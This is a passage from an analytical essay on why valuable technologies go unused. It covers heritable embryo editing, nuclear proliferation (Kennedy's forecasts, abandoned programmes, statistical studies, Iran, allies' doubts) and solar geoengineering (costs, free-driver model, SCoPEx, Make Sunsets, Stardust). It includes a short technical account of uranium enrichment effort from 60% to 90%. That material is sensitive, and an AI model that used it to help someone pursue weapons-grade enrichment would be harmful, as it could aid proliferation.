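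The procedure itself might be cheap. Lucas Harrington, who co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for some gene therapies in patients. If he is right, heritable editing may become cheap before it becomes reliable.

### The funding rider and work abroad

Anyone who wants to implant an edited embryo in an American clinic needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration. For about a decade, Congress has included a provision in each year's spending bills that bars the agency from considering such proposals. Researchers call it the Aderholt Amendment, after the congressman who introduced it. Because the agency cannot approve an application, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is in effect illegal. Privately funded laboratories may still edit embryos that they will not implant.

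This ban is fragile because Congress has to renew it every year. Some observers told NPR in 2025 that the Trump administration's support for IVF and dislike of regulation might lead to looser rules. Manhattan Genomics said it was campaigning to revise the rider. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments, as a way round the federal prohibitions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

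Companies can also go abroad. Denecke suggested that Bootstrap Bio might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules for clinical studies. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates. Berry said that with enough funding a company could "probably get this done" in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months.

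Working in a permissive country removes the legal obstacle but not the others. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable human editing. Investors would still have to worry about harm to a child, and mosaicism is a risk wherever the laboratory is. None of these companies has announced a pregnancy.

### Why screening is on sale and editing is not

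Neither embryo screening nor embryo editing has been proven in adults, yet companies freely sell screening, partly because its failures do less harm. If a polygenic score is worthless, the parents lose money and have the same kind of child they would have had by choosing an embryo at random. If an edit goes wrong, a child may be born with a new disease and pass it on. In terms of the ten-actor illustration, the loss from failure is small for screening and very large for editing, so even a modest risk of error can outweigh editing's benefit.

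The law also treats choosing and editing embryos differently. An American company can sell an embryo score without proving that it works, but editing requires permission that nobody can get. Cost is a weaker explanation, given Harrington's estimate and Herasight's prices.

Opponents of screening will have to argue about inequality and about treating children as products, and better scores will make both worries more pressing. Most official objections to editing still begin with safety. The geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped organise the international summits, told Undark that the technique isn't safe enough yet but is "definitely getting there". If it becomes safe enough, societies that have relied on the safety argument will need another reason to refuse it.

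### Backlash or unreliability?

Nobody else is known to have created babies from edited embryos since He Jiankui did. His punishment may have deterred others, or the technique may have worked too poorly to attract anyone.

Unreliability alone did not stop He Jiankui from editing embryos, or surgeons from transplanting hearts in 1967. Some evidence also suggests that scientists are afraid to speak. In an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist reports hearing from researchers who privately favour a more liberal approach but stay quiet with He's imprisonment in mind. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, says a "gentleman's agreement" has limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and thinks Egli's team may have broken it. She also calls the team's work a gateway to editing for enhancement. Egli rejects that description because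 his team found the method toxic to embryos, and he thinks only a medical need could justify such a risk.

But most of Egli's embryos were still mosaics eight years after He's announcement, despite a better tool. A responsible clinic would have had good reason to wait even without a scandal or ban. Palmgren (2025) reports in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* that even proponents think clinical use is not imminent.

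The evidence so far suggests that unreliability was enough to keep established clinics away, and that the prison sentence and the bans did more than unreliability to deter reckless ones. The revival of 2025 does not settle the matter, because precise editing tools, wealthy investors and a sympathetic American government all arrived at roughly the same time. Mikhalchenko's six quiet years don't settle it either, because they began after He's arrest and so don't show whether anyone had been ready to follow him before it.

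Records from before November 2018 would help show whether the backlash stopped a cascade. It probably did if several fertility clinics had plans to implant edited embryos and dropped them after He's arrest. If no clinics had such plans, there may have been no cascade.

If published independent examinations of the three children whose embryos He edited showed good results, and clinics then began to apply for permission, this would suggest that fear of harm had held the clinics back. Nobody has reported problems in the twins, and some people already treat their births as proof of safety, according to Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer in Wisconsin. Saha thinks a real test of safety requires following a child over the long term.

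The clearest test of the two explanations would come from a country that allowed edited embryos to be implanted. If a well-funded company there still refused to start a pregnancy until it had solved mosaicism, unreliability would be the better explanation. The backlash would be the better explanation if clinics went ahead with today's methods as soon as they no longer risked prison.

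## Nuclear weapons: the spread that was forecast and did not come

Nuclear weapons are a better test of the claim about restraint than heritable editing, which does not yet work reliably enough to test it. Almost every state that has tried to explode a bomb has succeeded, the technology is much cheaper than it was in 1945, and politicians predicted long ago that many countries would acquire it.

In a televised presidential debate on 13 October 1960, John F. Kennedy predicted that "new inventions" would give 10, 15 or 20 nations a nuclear capacity by the end of the next presidential term. He probably meant the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that was then worrying American officials.

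As president he gave later dates. Kennedy (1963) argued for a ban on nuclear tests in *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, and said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world where "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the weapons. The table compares his numbers with the states that had tested a bomb or, in Israel's case, had probably built one in secret.

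| Year | Kennedy's number in 1963 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| 2026 | no forecast | 9 |

SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook, lists the nine nuclear-armed states as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The total has hardly changed since about 1990, when India and Pakistan could both assemble weapons and South Africa had six weapons. South Africa has since left the list and North Korea has joined it.

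### Programmes that stopped

About thirty states have at least looked into building a nuclear bomb, so many of the states that went without one had considered it seriously. Some made substantial progress before stopping.

| State | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Studied and designed a bomb from the late 1940s | Gave up in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 |
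| South Korea | Started a secret programme in the early 1970s | Dropped it under American pressure in the mid-1970s |
| Taiwan | Worked towards a bomb from the 1960s | Stopped under American pressure in 1977 and again in 1988 |
| Argentina and Brazil | Ran rival programmes with military involvement | Agreed to inspect each other in 1991 |
| Iraq | Tried to enrich uranium in secret | Lost the 1991 war, after which inspectors destroyed the programme |
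| Libya | Bought centrifuges and a bomb design | Handed them over after a deal with Washington and London in 2003 |
| South Africa | Built six bombs | Dismantled them by 1991 |

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear bombs and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993, after South Africa had dismantled them, and said the whole programme had cost less than 800 million rand. He said the country had disarmed because the threat had receded, with the Cold War ending and Cuban troops leaving Angola. Many historians suspect that the white government also didn't want to leave the bombs to its successors.

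*Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) describes South Africa as having many incentives to keep its weapons. It argues that states build and keep a bomb only when their security is threatened, the weapons suit the country's idea of itself, and some part of the bureaucracy wants them. Whatever its reasons, South Africa gave up a bomb that was cheap, finished and apparently in working order. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited, though Moscow had kept control of the codes.

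### Cost and reliability

The Manhattan Project, which produced the first American bombs, cost about $2 billion by 1945, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Most of that was spent making the explosive material. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a uranium bomb normally needs a concentration of about 90%.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall cylinder at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, so the gas near the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Engineers pass this gas through many machines in turn to enrich it further. The process uses roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, the older method. A centrifuge plant can also fit inside an ordinary-looking factory, which makes it easier to hide.

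Designing a bomb stopped being much of an obstacle even earlier. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from unclassified sources. They took about three years, and the laboratory concluded that their design would probably have worked.

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, took the designs home. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya reportedly paid up to $100 million. His sales did not start a rush to build bombs, which suggests that low cost is not enough to make nuclear weapons spread. Of his three known customers, only North Korea has built a bomb, and its first bombs used plutonium from its own reactor. Libya spent years buying centrifuges and never got a plant to work.

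First nuclear tests nearly always succeeded. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan all produced a nuclear explosion at the first attempt. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, well below what it had told China to expect. However, this record makes the technology look more reliable than it was, because only programmes that had already overcome most of their difficulties reached a test, and those of Iraq, Libya and Syria did not.

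Trying to build a bomb can also provoke an attack long before there is one to test. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. A weak state with alarmed enemies still can't rely on completing a bomb programme, even though bombs themselves were reliable by the 1950s.

### Rich states abstained and poorer ones built

Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden could all have built nuclear weapons decades ago. Japan holds about 45 tons of plutonium and could produce weapons within months, according to analysts cited by the Miami Herald. Hughes (2008) found that Japanese leaders had made sure constitutional and other legal limits did not significantly constrain the country from developing its own nuclear deterrent.

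China tested a bomb in 1964, a few years after a famine, and India tested one in 1974. Pakistan tested in 1998, when its income per person was below $1,000 a year and that of Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, was above $30,000. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, tested in 2006.

Rich states built nuclear weapons first and poorer ones followed, but no rich state that was abstaining when China first tested a bomb has built one since. Bostrom's standard for a change of attitude was about a decade, and these states have abstained for six. This pattern counts against the claim more than the low number of nuclear states does.

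Some governments did imitate others, but they were responding to particular rivals. The Soviet Union built a bomb because the United States had one. China built its own after the United States had threatened it and it had fallen out with the Soviet Union. India was reacting partly to China, and Pakistan to India. Governments seem to have cared less about how many other countries had built a bomb than about whether a rival had.

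### What the statistical studies found

Political scientists have tried to separate these influences by comparing all countries over time. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and divided the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models to estimate the chance that a country would take each step in a given year if it had not already done so. That chance was higher for countries with dangerous rivals and lower for those with a great power's protection or close ties to the world economy. Rising income increased the chance among poorer countries, but the effect weakened as countries grew rich. A state seems to need a certain amount of wealth to build a bomb, but wealth beyond that seems to give it little further reason to build one.

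In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) studied separately which countries had a nuclear weapons programme and which had weapons. They measured each country's latent capacity using factors such as uranium deposits, electricity output and the supply of engineers. Threats and technical capacity helped to predict which countries started a programme, while threats, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to predict which ended up with weapons. Capability therefore matters, as the claim implies, but it works together with fear of an enemy. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, though Jo and Gartzke did not find that the treaty had slowed the spread worldwide.

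Philipp Bleek's 2010 dissertation, subtitled *Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall*, examined whether one state's bomb leads its rivals to build their own and concluded that it rarely does. A later study by Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states under a nuclear power's protection were less likely to seek their own weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig, who introduced the journal issue containing that study, also report that technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, makes proliferation more likely, a finding that surprised many people.

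Nicholas Miller offers a different explanation for Bleek's result. In *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014), he argues that China's 1964 test did tempt other states, but that they held back partly because the United States feared a chain reaction and worked to prevent it. A committee that reported to President Johnson in January 1965 urged a much stronger policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed. On this account, Kennedy's forecast failed partly because his successors believed it and acted to stop the spread. Expecting a technology to spread can also help it spread, as when Bostrom's altruistic official builds it in the belief that others surely will.

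Miller's work on sanctions, also from 2014, explains why they look less effective than they are. From the late 1970s, American law threatened to cut off aid to states that acquired certain nuclear technology. The threat deterred most governments that depended on the United States from starting a weapons program. Those that started anyway, such as North Korea, had little to lose, so sanctions imposed on them usually failed. Anyone who looks only at imposed sanctions will therefore miss the cases where the threat worked. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he similarly argues that a civilian nuclear industry gives a country useful skills but also attracts scrutiny and gives the country more to lose.

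All these results rest on about ten states that acquired a bomb, which is very few for this kind of analysis. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Mark Bell tested 31 variables from the literature. He checked whether each one kept its effect when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether it helped predict cases not used to fit the model. Only a minority explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved prediction. The statistics are a reasonable guide to which explanations deserve attention, but not to how much each contributed.

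### Guarantees, treaty and export controls

An ally's promise of protection is probably the main reason some rich states have not built nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) argues that a state needs both a reason to build and the opportunity. Debs and Monteiro think a state has a reason only when it faces a serious threat without a reliable ally, and has the opportunity only if its own forces or its protector can deter an attack while it is still building. Japan and West Germany had the opportunity, but American protection gave them less of a reason. Libya and Iraq had reasons to build but lacked the strength to deter an attack.

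South Korea's history fits this theory closely. The withdrawal of a US division in 1971 prompted President Park Chung-hee to start a nuclear weapons programme. Washington later made him choose between the programme and the alliance, and he gave up the programme, including a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

Britain and France fit this pattern less well, since both built bombs while the United States was pledged to defend them. The French didn't fully trust that pledge, because they doubted that an American president would risk an attack on New York to defend Paris. Both countries also thought a great power ought to have the bomb.

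The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to acquire the weapons and accepts IAEA inspections. None of these members has built a bomb while remaining in the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested. This record overstates the treaty's effect, because states that don't want a bomb are also the most willing to sign. But inspections give each member some assurance that its neighbours are abstaining too, which removes one reason to build. Argentina and Brazil set up a similar inspection arrangement between themselves.

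Export controls have mainly delayed weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the test, the main exporting countries agreed on common rules, which Khan's network evaded for years. The controls still forced Libya to buy in secret from middlemen, which is one reason it ended up with crates of parts and no working plant.

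These constraints complicate the idea that nuclear weapons became cheaper. While centrifuges were getting cheaper, a rich trading country with an American alliance faced growing penalties for defying the governments that forbid the bomb. A defender of the claim could therefore fairly say that, counting those penalties, nuclear weapons never became cheap for Germany or Japan. But this defence weakens the claim, because if other governments can keep the total burden high for sixty years, cheaper machinery does not guarantee that restraint will end.

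The existing nuclear states also tried to stop others from getting the bomb, because each new nuclear state took away some of their advantage and some of their safety. Earlier adopters of IVF had no such motive, since a clinic in Melbourne lost almost nothing when one opened in Virginia.

### How much of it was ethical

Much of this abstention came from self-interest rather than ethics, because governments expected an ally to protect them or feared losing that ally. AI Impacts would not count such cases as resisted temptations.

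Sweden has one of the stronger claims to have rejected the bomb on moral grounds. Opposition was strong there, particularly among women in the governing Social Democratic party, and Swedes debated the question publicly for a decade. But Swedish officers also worried that a bomb would use up the money for conventional forces, and many assumed that the West would help in a war.

The memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has made nuclear weapons deeply unpopular in Japan. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced in 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let others bring them in. Yet Sato strongly favoured a Japanese bomb, according to the Stimson Center's *Japan's Strategic Future and Implications for the US-Japan Alliance*. After the Chinese test, his government commissioned secret studies of the costs and benefits. Public revulsion seems to have constrained Sato without changing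 his view, though such a constraint may still last a long time.

Moral objections may have done more to prevent the use of nuclear weapons than their possession. Nobody has exploded one in war since August 1945, although the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam against enemies who had none in the field. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint largely to a moral taboo.

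In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how firm the taboo is among the American public. They asked people to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. For many respondents, then, reliability outweighed the taboo, as the claim predicts. Presidents, who would have to deal with the precedent they set, have so far been more cautious than the people in the survey.

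### Iran after the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked the country again from 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors have been unable since the first strikes to check Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

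The step from 60% to 90% is short because most of the effort goes into the early stages. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units. They give uranium with a share x of uranium-235 the value

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and the work needed is the value of the product plus that of the waste, minus that of the starting material, each multiplied by its mass. Making one kilogram at 90% from natural uranium takes about 193 units if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Starting from uranium at 60%, with waste at 20%, takes little more than 2.

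A small hidden plant could therefore be enough. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says it will resume inspections when conditions allow. But Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes Iranians and their leaders arguing intensely over whether to stay. Russia's *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026) reported that on 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided.

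Other governments could draw opposite conclusions from the war. Iran stopped just short of a bomb and was attacked twice, while North Korea, which now has perhaps 60 warheads, was not. Libya's ruler gave up his programme and was overthrown eight years later with the help of Western bombing. These examples suggest that a state is safer if it completes a bomb. But the strikes on Iran also showed that a state can be attacked before it finishes, and few states that might try to build a bomb have a protector who would prevent that.

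### Allies with doubts

If American guarantees were keeping rich countries from building nuclear weapons, their restraint should be weakening now that American protection is less certain. The most visible weakening is in South Korean public opinion. A Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults on 25–27 August 2026 found 65% in favour of nuclear weapons and 30% against, as Kim Da-un (2026) reported for the news site iNews24. Even among supporters of the governing Democratic Party, 60% were in favour. President Trump had just ordered a sharp cut in the annual joint military exercise, which ended the week before the poll, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

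The exercise can't account for much of this, though, because support was already above 70% in a 2024 poll by a different sponsor. South Koreans have wanted a bomb for years, but their government has not built one and is instead pursuing nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. In a survey reported in Yonhap's *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026), 58% of Americans supported that plan and 71% opposed a South Korean bomb.

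People with influence are more cautious. The Centre for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed officials, parliamentarians, academics and executives in South Korea and Japan. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that 75% of the South Koreans and nearly 80% of the Japanese surveyed were unsure or opposed their country acquiring nuclear weapons. About 80% of the Japanese public doesn't support it either.

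American experts have started to discuss "friendly proliferation", meaning the spread of nuclear weapons to allies. Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 of them, and 40 said that the subject came up frequently in their circles, whereas it had been marginal in 2016. Those who discuss the idea don't necessarily endorse it. But South Korea's programme of the 1970s ended because Washington firmly opposed it, and an American government that tolerated such programmes would remove one of the strongest restraints on them.

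European governments that doubt the United States have so far looked for another protector. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should seek the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons, and he welcomed France's offer to discuss extending its deterrent. SIPRI notes that several states, including Germany, want arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones. In March 2026 President Macron said he had ordered more French warheads.

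Saudi Arabia has made the most explicit threat to match a rival's nuclear weapons. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. In September 2025 the kingdom signed a defence pact with Pakistan that treats an attack on either country as an attack on both. The two governments have deliberately left unclear whether the pact covers Pakistan's nuclear weapons. It may substitute for a Saudi bomb, at least while Iran has none.

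Weaker American guarantees have therefore changed what allies debate, and perhaps how they prepare, more than whether they build weapons. No American ally has left the treaty or is known to have restarted a weapons programme. This is only modestly reassuring, because the doubts are recent and a bomb takes time to build. APLN's *The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan* concludes that a Japanese bomb would probably not be worth building unless the alliance with the United States collapsed. It also notes that a government that waited for the collapse might start too late.

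The CSIS survey suggests that a cascade could start with Japan or South Korea. If either acquired the bomb, support for doing the same could rise rapidly in the other, and might rise more than it would after a cut in American troops. Victor Cha, who helped to lead the survey, warns in Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* that a South Korean bomb could set off a "nuclear domino chain" that included Japan and Taiwan. Dozens of poorer or more distant states could go nuclear without much effect on Japan's decision, but a South Korean bomb would matter more, much as a rioter in Granovetter's model can give a friend's choice to join twice the weight of a stranger's.

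## Solar geoengineering: cheap on paper and still undeployed

Many rich states went without nuclear weapons even though the weapons worked. Solar geoengineering, which would deliberately cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, is at a much earlier stage. According to published estimates, one large country could pay for it, but nobody has tried it on a scale that could change the temperature. Opponents have also stopped several experiments that might have shown how safe it is.

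### How it would work and what could go wrong

The method researchers discuss most is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide or ready-made reflective particles into the stratosphere, about 20 km up. Sulphur dioxide reacts with water vapour there to form droplets that scatter some of the sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect, and scientists observed cooling after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that climate models and past eruptions show that global temperatures could start to fall within months.

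The effects on particular places are much less certain. The cooling would be uneven and would change rainfall, and in some regions models differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Part of this uncertainty comes from flaws in the models and part from natural chaos in the climate, which research cannot remove. Sulphate droplets also damage the ozone layer and heat the stratosphere. The Keutsch Group, a Harvard laboratory that studies stratospheric chemistry, describes the heating as poorly understood.

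The particles fall out of the air, so someone would have to keep replacing them while carbon dioxide continued to accumulate. If the spraying stopped after decades, the warming it had masked could arrive quickly, a danger researchers call termination shock.

### What it would cost

| Estimate | Assumption | US dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, cost | A small fleet of aircraft lifts a million tonnes of sulphur compounds, enough to offset about half the warming so far | 1–2 billion |
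| AI Impacts, direct cost | Enough particles to stop or reverse warming | 1–10 billion |
| AI Impacts, side effects | Less solar power and possibly smaller harvests | About 100 billion or less |
| AI Impacts, damage avoided | Worldwide, by mid-century | 1–10 trillion |
| AI Impacts, net gain to one large country | It adds geoengineering to its climate policies or substitutes it for them | About 10 billion |

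The first figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) and the others from AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger. All are estimates for a system that does not exist. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) describes the equipment for large-scale spraying as immature. The direct costs also exclude compensation for anyone whose rains failed and the cost of defending the programme against governments that wanted it stopped.

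Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the damage avoided worldwide. But one country would be making the decision, and the cost would be significant compared with what that country stands to gain.

### The free driver

Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem. Each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone, so countries cut too little. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman pointed out that geoengineering reverses this. If one country can afford to cool the whole planet, the country that wants the most cooling, which they called a free driver, decides how much everyone gets.

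Suppose that country i wants g_i degrees of cooling and suffers a loss of (G − g_i)² when the planet cools by G degrees. Suppose also that spraying costs almost nothing and nobody can remove the particles. Any country that wants more cooling than there is will add some, so G ends up equal to the largest g_i.

Suppose five countries want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3 degrees of cooling, and each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. The fifth country, the free driver, sprays until the planet has cooled by 1.3 degrees, although the average wish is 0.5. The five losses then add up to 4.2, compared with 1.0 if the planet had cooled by the average and 2.25 if nobody had sprayed. With these invented numbers, the free driver leaves the group worse off than no spraying would.

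The model leaves out retaliation. Opponents could release gases or soot that warm the planet. Game theorists whose work LSE describes have examined whether that threat might deter a free driver and make countries more willing to sign a treaty. Opponents could also use ordinary pressure. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, says in Hiar's *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026) that the United States and China "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to". The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

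The free-driver problem also makes imitation less likely. A country whose neighbour cools the planet gets the cooling without doing anything, so it has no reason to add more unless it wanted more to begin with. Richer countries might still join in, but mainly to gain some control over the amount. Heart transplants were easier to imitate in this respect, because a hospital had to do its own operations to treat its own patients, even if its neighbour already did them.

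### Opposition to experiments

Heninger attributes the lack of geoengineering to a lack of outdoor experiments. Large countries are the most likely users, but they won't act until such experiments have shown that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and the reports they write for the UN's climate panel don't recommend experiments, so government agencies rarely fund them. When a team does propose one, environmental groups campaign against it, with Indigenous groups as allies where possible.

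Scientists once avoided even writing about solar geoengineering. They published one or two papers a year until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo with an essay. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year, but experiments did not increase at the same pace.

Heninger finds two other common explanations insufficient. One is that geoengineering would give governments an excuse to stop cutting emissions. He argues that their existing policies are hardly those of a rational planner, so nobody can say how they would respond. The other is that no international body exists to govern geoengineering. He replies that large countries often pursue their own interests where international law is unclear.

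AI Impacts estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for the world as a whole, but it is uncertain who could capture that value. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of its first three case studies, calls this uncertainty "the biggest reason for doubt" that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The summary finds the lack of research puzzling but not the lack of deployment so far, because warming is not yet very costly and geoengineering would cool the planet quickly once someone started.

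The case study also claims that geoengineering is much less risky than letting climate change continue. This is hard to reconcile with its own explanation that too little research exists for governments to know. GAO calls the effects "highly uncertain".

### SCoPEx

The best-known blocked experiment is Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), led by the chemist Frank Keutsch and the physicist David Keith, who proposed it in 2014. A balloon with airboat propellers would release 100 g to 2 kg of mineral dust, probably calcium carbonate, at an altitude of about 20 km. The propellers would stir the dust into a plume a kilometre long, then carry instruments back through it, ideally for more than 24 hours, to measure how the particles clumped, reacted and scattered light. The team hoped that calcium carbonate would harm the ozone layer less than sulphate. If they also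 tested sulphate, they would release less of it than an airliner does in a minute.

In 2019 Harvard appointed an independent committee to oversee the project. The team then planned a flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. It would have tested only the balloon and its controls and released nothing.

The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, wrote that there were "no acceptable reasons" for allowing the project in Sweden or elsewhere. Goering (2021) reported that the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight on 31 March 2021 under pressure from Saami and environmental groups. The corporation still said SCoPEx fitted its mission, according to The Harvard Crimson. Harvard's committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had consulted the Swedish public, including Indigenous people.

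The flight never took place. Keith moved to Chicago in 2023, and late that year the team told the committee it planned to suspend the project. Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project had ended. Keith blamed critical news coverage and pressure from activists, telling Frumkin and Peng that the experiment "got blown out of proportion" (*Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*). The committee never rejected the experiment, and it ended its work by recommending how Harvard should consult local people before any future flight (SCoPEx Advisory Committee, 2024).

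Opponents had what Bostrom calls a fear of success. They feared that a harmless experiment would make the next one easier and give governments an excuse to burn more fossil fuel. Neither fear depended on whether releasing two kilograms of chalk was safe, so Harvard could not have answered them by making the experiment safer.

### Make Sunsets

While Harvard's committee was still deliberating, two American entrepreneurs went ahead without one. Miller recounts in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that Luke Iseman began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico in April 2022. He and Andrew Song founded Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" and claims that each gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

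Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company about possible effects on air quality, a demand that some experts attributed to politics. The launches continue. SRM360's *Make Sunsets*, an entry in a database of outdoor experiments, reports that the company has launched more than 160 balloons carrying over 140 kg in total since February 2023, and that more than 870 people have bought credits.

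Make Sunsets' total is about one seven-millionth of the million tonnes that the World Economic Forum's estimate assumes for a single year. Lifting a million tonnes would take over a billion balloons carrying less than a kilogram each. Reynolds and Wagner explored in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* whether private groups could cool the planet with many small balloons, but Make Sunsets is nowhere near doing so.

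### Stardust and the British programme

Stardust Solutions is a more serious company. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, two of whom had been nuclear physicists for their government. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the money came from Lowercarbon Capital, the Agnelli family's investment company and others. Stardust wants to sell to governments and employs a Washington lobbying firm. In a 2023 presentation to investors, it projected full deployment as early as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, though it now disowns that plan.

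In May 2026 the company revealed that its particles are spheres of amorphous silica half a micron across, some with a core of calcium carbonate. Until then it had required outside scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could study its technology. It has also published its own safety principles, which critics say amounts to assessing itself. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit on geoengineering governance, objected that developers cannot "self-certify" that they meet their own standards.

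Stardust said in 2025 that it would begin "outdoor contained experiments" the following April. A jet would draw stratospheric air into an onboard chamber and mix it with the particles there, so that none escaped. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, the company now has no plans for outdoor tests. Its chief executive told Meyer (2025) that the company would not deploy anything until governments authorised it. On 3 December 2026, one of Stardust's founders and three co-authors argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need.

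Governments have been reluctant to fund field research, and Britain is the main exception. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million to study whether cooling methods could ever be "feasible, scalable, safe, and governable". The programme includes a few small outdoor experiments, which the agency says it funds only where researchers can't answer the question with models.

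Part of the money goes to research on governance, and the results so far are discouraging. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. No group agreed on rules for aerosol injection. Players representing states used the vague boundary between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often ignored the scientists in the room.

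### Bans and proposed moratoriums

The widest existing agreement dates from 2010, when members of the UN biodiversity convention called for no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity to take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision is not binding and exempts small experiments in controlled settings. The United States never joined the convention.

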